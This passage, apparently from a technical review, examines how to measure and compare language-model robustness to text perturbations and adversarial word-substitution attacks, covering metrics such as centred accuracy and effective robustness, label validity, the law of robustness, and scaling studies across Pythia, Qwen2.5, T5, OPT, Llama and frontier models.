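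Retention is the most informative of these for noise and deleted words, but it becomes unreliable when clean accuracy is close to guessing. If a model has 40% clean accuracy on three labels, the denominator is only 6.7 points. With 1,000 items, the standard error of an accuracy near 40% is about 1.5 points, enough to move R by more than 20 points. Retention also treats guessing as the lowest accuracy a model can fall to, but attacks can push accuracy far below that. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%, which gives a retention of −52%. For attacks, accuracy after the attack and the success rate are easier to interpret.

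### When perturbed input pushes a model towards one label

A perturbation can lower accuracy by removing information the model needs or by pushing the model towards one label on almost every item. A model that answers "neutral" to nearly all inference items gets about a third of them right, even if it is still more confident in each of the other labels on the items where that label is correct.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured this push, called answer bias, by the share of items that receive a model's most frequent answer. Deleting the nouns from MNLI raised that share from 38% to 65% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

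Centred accuracy corrects for a model's constant lean towards particular answers. The model gives each possible answer a score, usually the logarithm of the answer's probability. For each perturbation, the researcher averages each answer's score over all the items, subtracts that average, and then picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose that, with nouns removed, the average scores are −2.0 for entailment, −0.4 for neutral and −1.8 for contradiction, and that one item gets −1.2, −0.6 and −2.3. The raw choice is neutral. After the subtraction the scores are 0.8, −0.2 and −0.5, so the centred choice is entailment, the only answer that scored above its average. The correction doesn't use the true labels.

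DeepSeek-V4-Pro retains 22% of its above-chance performance on MNLI without nouns by raw accuracy, and 49% by centred accuracy. Centring also reduces GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points. The choice of measure can change the order of two models. Mistral Large 3 retains 36% by raw accuracy, which is better than DeepSeek's raw figure but worse than its centred one. Mistral's centred figure is unknown because no answer scores were available.

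Centred accuracy better measures how much a model can still tell from a damaged text. Raw accuracy is closer to what a user would get, since a model that answers "neutral" to everything is of little use whatever its hidden scores are. Centring makes most sense when the labels are roughly balanced. If 90% of the items were neutral, subtracting the averages would remove a correct bias towards "neutral".

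### Accuracy beyond what the clean score predicts

More accurate models usually do better on unfamiliar inputs too, so a gain under perturbation may just reflect general accuracy. Image researchers have a measure that tries to separate robustness from general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and on other sets, including ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set. For the 78 models with ordinary training, ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly.

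They turned this pattern into a baseline by fitting a straight line to the accuracies on the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy x should have under the shift is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b),

where expit reverses the logit and w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy under the shift minus β(s_clean).

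*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives w = 0.76 and b = −1.49 for average accuracy over several shifted versions of ImageNet. A model with 76% clean accuracy has a logit of 1.15, so its predicted logit under the shift is 0.76 × 1.15 − 1.49 ≈ −0.61, which is 35% accuracy. For a second model with 84% clean accuracy, the prediction is 44%. The second model should therefore be 9 points ahead under the shift without any special robustness. If it actually scored 42% and the first model 38%, the second would still be more accurate, but its effective robustness would be about −2 points, against +3 for the first.

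These are close to the clean accuracies of the LSTM (76%) and BERT (83.5%) that Hsieh and colleagues compared on MultiNLI. The fitted line comes from photographs, so we can't use it to predict how those two should perform. A baseline for them would need many ordinary text models with a range of clean accuracies, all tested with the same attack. Without one, we can't say how much of BERT's lower attack success rate (75% against the LSTM's 95%) we would see in any model with 84% accuracy. Such a baseline may well be feasible for language, because earlier work found the same linear pattern among question-answering models, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues note in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021).

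Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, had the same difficulty comparing two sizes of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The larger one was more robust to all eight types of change they tried. They say its better accuracy on ordinary data could explain part of the gap, but they don't determine how much.

Effective robustness can also mislead, because it can rise while the model gets worse. Taori and colleagues found this with image models trained on deliberately perturbed images. On sets of near-identical video frames, where a model is scored on its worst frame, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 models (a common image design) trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same design without the special training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative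 robustness, which is how much a method changes accuracy under the shift, and say a useful method should improve both.

The result also depends on the baseline. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits the line to models trained from scratch, so that a pretrained model's effective robustness measures what pretraining added. This seems to be what we want for BERT and the LSTM. But *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the comparison can reverse when the models learned from different data. The paper tested models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust when the clean test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was held-out YFCC photographs.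 A model scores lower on a clean test unlike its training data, so the line predicts a lower score for it under the shift, which the model then exceeds.

Shi and colleagues address this by predicting accuracy on shifted data from two clean tests, one for each kind of training data. In an experiment with 148 models, those trained on ImageNet had 3.9 points of effective robustness on one set of small photographs when the prediction used a single clean test, and 0.6 points when it used two. A clean score on one review benchmark may likewise be an unfair baseline for comparing a BERT pretrained on books and encyclopedias with an LSTM trained only on labelled reviews.

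### Altered items whose label has changed

All of these measures depend on a perturbed item keeping its original label. Hsieh and colleagues' human check suggested that much of the gap between their LSTM and BERT came from reviews whose correct label had changed.

Estimates of how common these cases are vary widely. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 people judged over 3,000 sentiment texts, some unaltered and the rest altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the label of 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. Participants kept the original label for 86% of texts altered by TextFooler, slightly below the 89% for unaltered texts, but for only 55% of texts altered by BAE,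 which uses a language model to suggest replacements.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) got far worse results in *Adversarial GLUE*, where at least four of five annotators gave the original label to only about 10% of the items altered by 14 attack methods. Chen, Gao and colleagues' annotators accepted 20% of the samples from a synonym attack, 25.5% from an attack that uses BERT's suggestions, and 31.5% from a typo attack. Wang and colleagues' stricter standard must explain some of the disagreement with Dyrmishi and colleagues, because it is much harder to get four of five people to agree on the original label than to get one person to choose it. The tasks matter too, because Wang and colleagues included three inference tasks, where a single word can change the answer, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used only sentiment.

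Invalid items may not lower every model's accuracy equally. An attack may have to change more words to fool a stronger model, and Chen, Gao and colleagues found that larger changes were mostly less valid. More of the stronger model's recorded failures would then be false, which would make its advantage look too small. Hsieh and colleagues found the opposite on Yelp, with more invalid examples for the LSTM. I don't think there is a general rule, so the only safe approach is to have people label the altered texts separately for each model.

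Another option is to tighten an attack's rules. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match what human raters accept and added a grammar checker, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of that fall may come from rejecting harmless synonyms, so the true rate could lie in between. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over an earlier genetic attack came from looser rules. TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. Under equal rules, the genetic search succeeded more often. More recently, *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) had a language model write the changes, and human judges found the results more valid than those of TextFooler or BAE.

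### How hard the attack tries

Adversarial examples built to fool one model are a weaker test of another. Wang and colleagues made the AdvGLUE benchmark by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, and kept only examples that fooled all three. These examples also lowered the average score of ELECTRA, another pretrained Transformer, from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7. But this fixed set measures how far a model shares the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. A model with different weaknesses could do well on AdvGLUE and still fail under an attack aimed at that model.

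Selecting items by one model's failures can also produce sudden jumps in accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply among models with higher clean accuracy. This jump came from the choice of photographs, but a comparison of only a weak and a strong model could make it look like a sudden gain in robustness.

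The number of altered versions tested per sentence matters at least as much. Chen, Gao and colleagues took sentences from short film reviews, made at least 100 versions of each with random typos at several degrees of damage, and tested RoBERTa-base on them. In the table below, the average column gives accuracy over all the versions, and the worst-case column gives the share of sentences for which the model got every version right.

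| Degree of damage | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% |

At the lightest damage, the model loses 5 points of accuracy on average and 60 points in the worst case. If each altered version of a sentence had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, the model would make no errors on ten versions with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and none on a hundred with probability 0.6%. In practice errors cluster on certain sentences, which is presumably why the model got every version right for over a third of all sentences. "Accuracy under typos" can therefore mean 90% or 35%, and two such figures are comparable only if both models were tested on the same number of versions per sentence.

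Typos aimed at important words don't always lower worst-case accuracy more than random typos do. When Chen, Gao and colleagues targeted the words that most affected the model's confidence, average accuracy at the lightest damage fell further than under random typos, to 71.7%, but worst-case accuracy was much higher, at 66.3%. They suggest that the targeted attack has a smaller space to search because it is confined to a few important words. It would help if all papers reported what an attack requires as well as how well it succeeds. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (2024) does this by comparing attacks on the errors they cause, the size of the change and the amount of computing they use.

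### A corrected attack success rate

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that the usual attack success rate exaggerates how well attacks work. Their corrected rate is still a share of the items that the model first got right, but an altered text x′ counts as a success only if it meets three conditions:

- the model's answer to x′ differs from the original label
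- the true label of x′ is still the original label
- a detector, trained to recognise altered texts, classifies x′ as genuine

They fine-tuned 19 models on natural language inference (MNLI) and news topic classification, and ran five attacks on 100 examples from each task. GPT-4 judged whether the true label had changed. The detector was a BERT model trained on TextFooler's output. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%.

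Most of that fall probably comes from the detector. On MNLI, the true label changed for about 40% of items under three of the five attacks, apparently including TextFooler. Removing 40 points from 94.9% would leave about 55%, so the detector must account for the rest of the fall. It also performed best here, because it had trained on this attack. A detector is a sensible part of a deployed system, but its success is weak evidence that GPT-2 XL itself is robust. The detector also wrongly flagged 6.6% of genuine MNLI items and 0.8% of genuine news items.

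The 40% is uncertain as well. Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 gets 10% to 20% of the labels wrong, so it would mark a fair number of labels as changed even if none had. The most useful part of their metric for comparing models is the condition on the true label, judged where possible by people rather than GPT-4. This condition matters less on news topics, where they found changed labels for 11% to 32% of items.

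### Checking a claim of a "smaller loss"

- What were the clean accuracies? If they differ by more than a few points, compare accuracy under perturbation and retention as well as the drop.
- Was either model close to guessing before the perturbation? If so, it had almost nothing to lose.
- Does either model give one answer to most of the perturbed items? Then look for centred accuracy, for both models or for neither.
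- Would an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy have done as well? Answering this takes a baseline of many models.
- Did people label the altered items afresh, and separately for each model?
- Did the attack search for each model's own weak points, with the same number of tries and the same limits on edits?
- Were there enough items to rule out chance?

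## Do more parameters make a model more robust?

BERT is far larger than the LSTMs in these comparisons, so some of its advantage may come from size rather than from attention or pretraining. A theorem explains why a small model might be fragile, but experiments comparing models of several sizes within one family give much less clear-cut results.

### The universal law of robustness

A model generally needs about n parameters to fit n training labels, yet neural networks often have far more. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, fitting the labels smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting them.

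Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. If L is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2, so an attacker limited to small changes has little effect.

The theorem concerns models that fit their training labels more closely than the labels deserve. If two readers would give a lukewarm review different labels, no rule based on the text can predict every label, and the unpredictable part has an average variance σ², the noise level. Suppose a model's mean squared error on its training examples is at most σ² − ε, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability over the draw of the training data,

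Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of coordinates in each input, p the number of parameters, and C a factor that changes only logarithmically with the other quantities. The bound covers every function in the model family at once, so a better training method can't get round it.

Leaving aside C and ε/σ, the bound is √(nd/p). With 20,000 examples of 1,000 coordinates each, nd is 20 million, so the bound is 1 for a model with 20 million parameters. Halving it takes four times as many parameters, or 80 million, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. With only 20,000 parameters, one per label, the bound is about 32. A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, d times as many as are needed to fit the labels at all.

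The proof first bounds the probability that one function, chosen before the data exist, fits the labels. It relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. Under isoperimetry, f(x) differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. If the labels are +1 and −1 at random, a function that fits them must take both values often, but a smooth function takes at least one of them very rarely. The probability that it fits all n examples is therefore at most roughly exp(−nd/L²). The probability that any of N such functions fits is at most exp(log N − nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a finite set with log N close to p, so a fit is very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

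The theorem has these assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as random points on a sphere do, or come from a mixture of distributions that satisfy it.
- The labels contain noise, and the model's training error is below the noise level.
- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is enormous.

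*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the law's assumptions, including isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers further cases, including models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. It also restates the original law with explicit constants, including a factor of ε/512 in front of the square root. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the guaranteed bound exceeds 1 only when nd is more than 26 million times p. The bound is therefore too weak to show much about any particular model, and the law is useful mainly for showing how the bound changes with n, d and p.

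### What the law leaves open

The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Adding parameters lowers the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a function whose constant is near the bound, so a large model may be just as fragile as a small one. A small model can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early might do this, and cite experiments in which it helped.

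The law also shows that a model can fit its training data exactly and still be smooth. Suppose all the training inputs are at least a distance of 1 apart, which is very likely for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. Put a smooth bump around each one, with a height equal to its label:

f(x) = Σᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖) · yᵢ

where g is 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1. At each training input only its own bump counts, so f gives exactly the right label. Writing f down takes n(d + 1) numbers, which almost matches the law's nd.

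This function only memorises. It returns 0 for nearly every new input, because nearly all of them lie outside the bumps. So a model can store labels without becoming fragile around the stored items, but smoothness in the law's sense is a much weaker property than genuine robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Among networks trained to resist attacks, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If this effective dimension is between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 and 10 million, which is closer to the observed range than the 60,000 parameters that one per image would give.

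The law is harder to apply to language models because it isn't clear what n and d should be. If n counts only the labelled examples in a typical fine-tuning set, about 20,000, even a BERT with 110 million parameters may exceed nd, and the law gives no reason to expect more parameters to improve robustness. If n counts the words of the pretraining text, even the largest models have fewer than nd parameters. But the law then applies only to models that have fitted the unpredictable part of that text, and a model trained on most passages only once or twice probably hasn't fitted it.

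Text attacks also don't move an input by a small distance. Swapping a word for a synonym moves the input by the distance between the two word vectors, and the model learns those vectors too. Doubling every vector and adjusting the next layer to compensate would halve the Lipschitz constant without changing any answers. Some parts of a language model may have no finite Lipschitz constant (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*), and for those parts the law is true but uninformative.

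Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that a small Lipschitz constant does not make a model robust on its own. They bound how far a typo-like random change moves an internal value by

C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

where γ is the Lipschitz constant, c the largest change to any coordinate, n here the number of coordinates, m the number of inputs, φ the accepted probability of error, and C the largest average shift that the changes cause. They conclude that reducing γ can't help when C is large. Taken literally this is wrong, since C can be at most γc√n and so shrinks along with γ. But their experiments do show that perturbations push many internal values systematically in one direction, and that subtracting a constant from the affected scores can recover some accuracy. That is a cheap repair that adds no parameters.

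### Pythia and Qwen2.5 under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how size affects robustness on language tasks, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of each task, then ran the same attacks on all of them. The attacks add a short meaningless string and keep the whole original text, so the correct label should not change. The researchers checked a sample of the altered items by hand.

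As usual, their attack success rates count only items that the model first answered correctly. They repeated the experiments with at least three random seeds and reported the median, so their results depend less on luck in fine-tuning than those of the earlier comparisons with LSTMs.

Larger Pythia models resist the attack much better on IMDB film reviews. It succeeds on almost 100% of reviews for the smallest model and on under 20% for the largest. Clean accuracy also rises, from about 86% to 95.5%, so the largest model still classifies more than three quarters of all reviews correctly after the attack, while the smallest classifies almost none correctly.

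The pattern does not hold on other tasks. In spam detection, the attack succeeds more often on the Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than on the one with 124 million. A difference in ability can't explain this, because both models presumably have clean accuracy near the 98% to 99% of the smallest and largest models in the family. In the WordLength task, which asks which of two words is longer, size makes no difference to robustness, although clean accuracy improves with size from about 88% to 96%. The model is instructed to ignore everything after the second word in that task.

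These results are consistent with the law, because its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can fall while the models' actual constants stay the same. The bound is about 39 times lower for the largest Pythia than for the smallest (the square root of their 1,500-fold difference in parameters), and seven times lower for the larger spam model than for the smaller. If models generally settled near the bound, some sign of these drops should appear on every task.

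Two of the other tasks, Helpful and Harmless, are difficult to interpret. The model has to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two conversations, and the smallest Pythia gets only about 60% right, when guessing would get 50%. If it knew the answer to 22% of the Helpful items and guessed the rest, it would get about 61% right, and nearly two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. We learn little about robustness when an attack overturns a lucky guess, and counting only the items the model first answered correctly doesn't exclude these guesses.

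For Qwen2.5, size seems to help somewhat on IMDB and Harmless, but not on spam and not clearly on Helpful. Robustness also differs less between sizes than in Pythia. The Qwen2.5 models span a narrower range of sizes, a factor of 28 instead of 1,500, but Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data matter as well.

These success rates depend on how long the attacker searches. The researchers ran the attack for five times as many steps on IMDB and spam as on WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%, so the rates are not comparable between tasks. Success against every model rises smoothly as the attacker searches longer. The attack needs more steps to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia models, but about the same number against every size of Qwen2.5. Each step takes more compute against a larger model, because the attacker has to run the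 model, so larger models in both families take more compute to attack.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Adversarial training means attacking a model, adding the altered items with their correct labels to its training data, and training it again. In each round, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly altered items and trained on 1,000 examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

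Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation, because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model. Part of their advantage per example may come from starting out more robust. Attack success rates fell at similar speeds for all model sizes, and a large model that started ahead kept its lead without widening it. Such a model would reach a given target sooner even if it learned no faster.

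The Pythia models' new robustness to spam attacks depended on where the added string appeared. When the string moved from the end of the text to a position nine tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When it moved to the beginning, no size kept much. This looks more like learning to discount strange text near the end than learning to read more reliably, and larger models seem better at doing so when the position changes slightly.

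In one comparison, training on a weak attack (items with random strings) improved robustness to a strong attack more in small models than in larger ones. The strong attack's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

Howe and colleagues also find that, at any fixed model size, the attacker gains if both sides double their computing power. The balance moves towards the defender as models grow, and if that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more computing power than defending it. This is an extrapolation from adversarially trained classifiers of up to about 12 billion parameters, mainly on spam and film reviews.

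### T5, OPT and Llama

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tests three other model families with a synonym-replacement attack. Besides IMDB, it uses SST-2 (sentiment in short review extracts), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), AG News (news topics) and DBpedia (encyclopedia topics). The table gives the attack success rate for a small and a large member of each family. The largest T5 model shown has 3 billion parameters because the paper gives two different IMDB results for the 11-billion-parameter model.

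| Family | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million → 3 billion | 85% → 64% | 73% → 84% | 96% → 87% | 58% → 21% | 60% → 13% |
| OPT, 125 million → 13 billion | 23% → 15% | 16% → 19% | 22% → 12% | 26% → 18% | 28% → 20% |
| Llama, 7 billion → 13 billion | 14% → 13% | 15% → 16% | 11% → 12% | 22% → 18% | 23% → 27% |

Larger T5 and OPT models usually resist the attack better, but both families have an exception on SST-2. The attack's success rate against OPT falls steadily from 16% to 10% as size grows to 6.7 billion parameters, then jumps to 19% at 13 billion. The jump could easily be an accident of one training run, and it shows how much a conclusion can depend on which two sizes researchers compare. The Llama models differ in size by less than a factor of two, so the small, inconsistent differences in their robustness are unsurprising.

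Robustness can vary much more with model family than with size. On IMDB, the attack succeeds on 64% of reviews for the 3-billion-parameter T5 and 17% for the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT. Yang and colleagues conclude that models like OPT and Llama, which only continue a text from left to right, are more robust than T5, which first encodes the whole input with a separate network. But on DBpedia the attack succeeds less often against the same T5 (13%) than the same OPT (24%), so this design difference can't be the whole explanation. The attack also replaced about 14% of the words in IMDB reviews for T5 and 4% for OPT, so the two tests may not have been equally hard.

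### Items on which the larger model does worse

A larger model can be more accurate on average and still do worse on some items. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, looked for such items among unaltered test questions, using five sizes of BERT that they pretrained themselves. Comparing one small model with one large model would not work, because even two BERT models of the same size, fine-tuned with different random seeds, disagree on about 8% of MNLI items, although their overall accuracies differ by only 0.1 points.

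They therefore pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned each of those models five times, for 50 models per size. For each item, they compared the share of small and large models that answered correctly. To measure the role of chance, they also compared two mixed groups, each half small and half large, which should differ only by luck. From the smallest BERT to the largest, the share of correct models fell by at least 40 points on 4.22% of MNLI items, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. After subtracting this chance rate, the larger model is worse on at least 3.9% of items, although its overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. Across three tasks, the larger model was worse on at least 1% to 4% of items, while overall accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points.

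Some of these items have bad labels. In a blind check, one of the researchers judged the label clearly correct for 66% of the MNLI items on which the large model was far worse, compared with 86% of the other items. But the large model was also far worse on some correctly labelled items, and Zhong and colleagues could not find a pattern in them.

When a large and a small model get different items right, their attack success rates are measured on partly different items. The large model's set probably contains more hard items, on which it is less confident and easier to fool, so its advantage would look smaller than it is. Attacking only the items that both models get right, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their 100 Yelp reviews, removes this difference but leaves mostly easy items.

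### Typos and formatting in frontier models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer and more capable models still lose accuracy under harmless changes. They altered standard benchmarks with typos and spacing errors, extra characters around the question ("padding"), added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. These changes are not adversarial attacks, and they are much more valid than most synonym attacks. A language model did most of the judging, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds of edit. They found that 99.8% of the cases kept all the information needed for the answer.

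The table shows the accuracy drop, in points, under the most harmful perturbation of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
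| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |

The two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, lose about as many points as the open models. Claude has the smallest average drop, while GPT-5 loses more than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale does not remove sensitivity to surface changes. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use. Letting Claude reason step by step first reduced its average drop on the most harmful word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

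Within a family, larger models lose slightly less accuracy to typos. The drop shrinks from 9.3 to 8.5 to 7.5 points across the three Qwen models, and from 9.4 to 7.1 between the two Llama 3.1 models. The effect of size is much less regular under padding, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen loses more than twice as many points as the 4-billion one. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 both have 70 billion parameters, but they lose 5.3 and 1.9 points under added context, so something other than size must account for that gap.

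The commercial models start from higher clean accuracy, so the same drop in points removes a smaller share of their above-chance accuracy. Taking the most harmful perturbation of each kind also exaggerates the drops, because random variation would usually put the lowest of several scores below the clean score even if the perturbations had no effect.

Another measure from Romanou and colleagues is more favourable to the commercial models. They record whether each item is right or wrong under each version of the prompt, then split the variance of those results into a part due to differences in difficulty between items and a part due to the same item's result changing between versions. Suppose a model always gets 70 out of 100 items right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right on half of the versions. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the unstable items contribute 0.2 ×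 0.25 = 0.05, so 31% of the variance comes from the wording. This share is roughly half for most of the open models and only a little over a quarter for the commercial ones, which are therefore steadier by this measure but still substantially affected by wording.

### What else changes with size

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than parameter count. Pythia comes closest to isolating size, because its models all have the same design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of public text. Zhong and colleagues used BERT models that also share a pretraining recipe, but they did not alter the test items.

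Qwen2.5's developers have not released its training data. Howe and colleagues estimate that the 0.5-billion model read about 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones about 10.5 trillion, so the larger models may have trained on less text. Larger models also wrote much of that text. If the small models learned some of their robustness from it, this would explain why robustness differs less between sizes than in Pythia. The models in Brittlebench were trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, and this training can differ between versions and sizes. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so comparing them with the open models tests overall capability rather than parameter count.

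Other evidence on size has similar limits. Hendrycks and colleagues compared BERT and ALBERT models in 2020 and also found that larger models are not necessarily more robust. The 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 3 are a more recent pair for comparison.

Even Pythia does not fully separate robustness from memorisation. A larger model trained on the same text can store more of it, so if IMDB reviews occur in the training text, the large models' advantage on IMDB could partly come from memory. Because every Pythia model was trained on the same amount of text, the largest had about 25 tokens per parameter and the smallest more than 20,000. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the effect of parameters alone, which Pythia measures, may be smaller than what a user gains by moving to a larger model.

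## Does broader pretraining text make a model more robust?

Larger models train on more text, which is usually also more varied. According to the coverage explanation, this variety makes their accuracy drop less under perturbation. Web pages contain misspellings, slang, paraphrases and many styles of writing, so an input that a researcher calls "perturbed" may resemble text the model was trained on.

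A model may have read "definately" in thousands of forum posts without ever reading the review into which a researcher inserts it. This kind of coverage is different from storing test items. It is also different from a general ability to ignore noise, which would help even with misspellings that nobody has written before. There is no sharp line between coverage and this general ability, because a model that reads enough different misspellings may learn how misspelling works in general.

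A seven-letter word has nearly 400 variants that are one typo away: 7 with a letter missing, 6 with two neighbouring letters swapped, 175 with a letter replaced and about 200 with a letter added. As a rough estimate, suppose writers misspell one word in 1,000. In 3 billion words, roughly the amount BERT was trained on, a word that accounts for one in every 10,000 would appear 300,000 times, about 300 of them misspelt. A word a thousand times rarer would appear 300 times, probably with no misspellings. In a trillion words, the common word would have about 100,000 misspellings and the rare one about 100. People also make some errors much more often than others. Coverage should therefore help most with common errors in common words, and much less with random letter changes in rare ones.

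### New topics and styles

The 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues is the best-known evidence for coverage in language models. It tested thirteen models on seven datasets covering sentiment, textual entailment, reading comprehension and sentence similarity. It changed the source of the test items rather than their wording, for example by training on reviews of American restaurants and testing on reviews of Japanese ones.

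The simplest model counted words and ignored their order. Others took word2vec or GloVe word vectors and either averaged them or fed them to an LSTM or a convolutional network, which reads short windows of words. The rest were pretrained Transformers, including BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The table shows some of the scores before and after the change of text. Similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

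| Trained on → tested on | LSTM with GloVe | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image captions → video captions | 79.8 → 43.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines → news sentences | 69.9 → 25.4 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Sentiment: short film reviews → long ones | 87.4 → 82.1 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
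| Sentiment: long film reviews → short ones | 91.3 → 79.9 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Sentiment: American restaurants → Japanese ones | 88.0 → 87.8 | 90.8 → 92.0 | 91.0 → 92.2 | 93.0 → 93.4 |

The paper's headline result is that, in the move from image to video captions, an LSTM's similarity score fell by over 35% while RoBERTa's rose slightly. The 35% is a fall in points, not a relative fall. An LSTM with word2vec vectors went from 75.7 to 38.3, losing about half its score. In the opposite direction, from video to image captions, RoBERTa lost 4.6 points and this LSTM lost 40.2.

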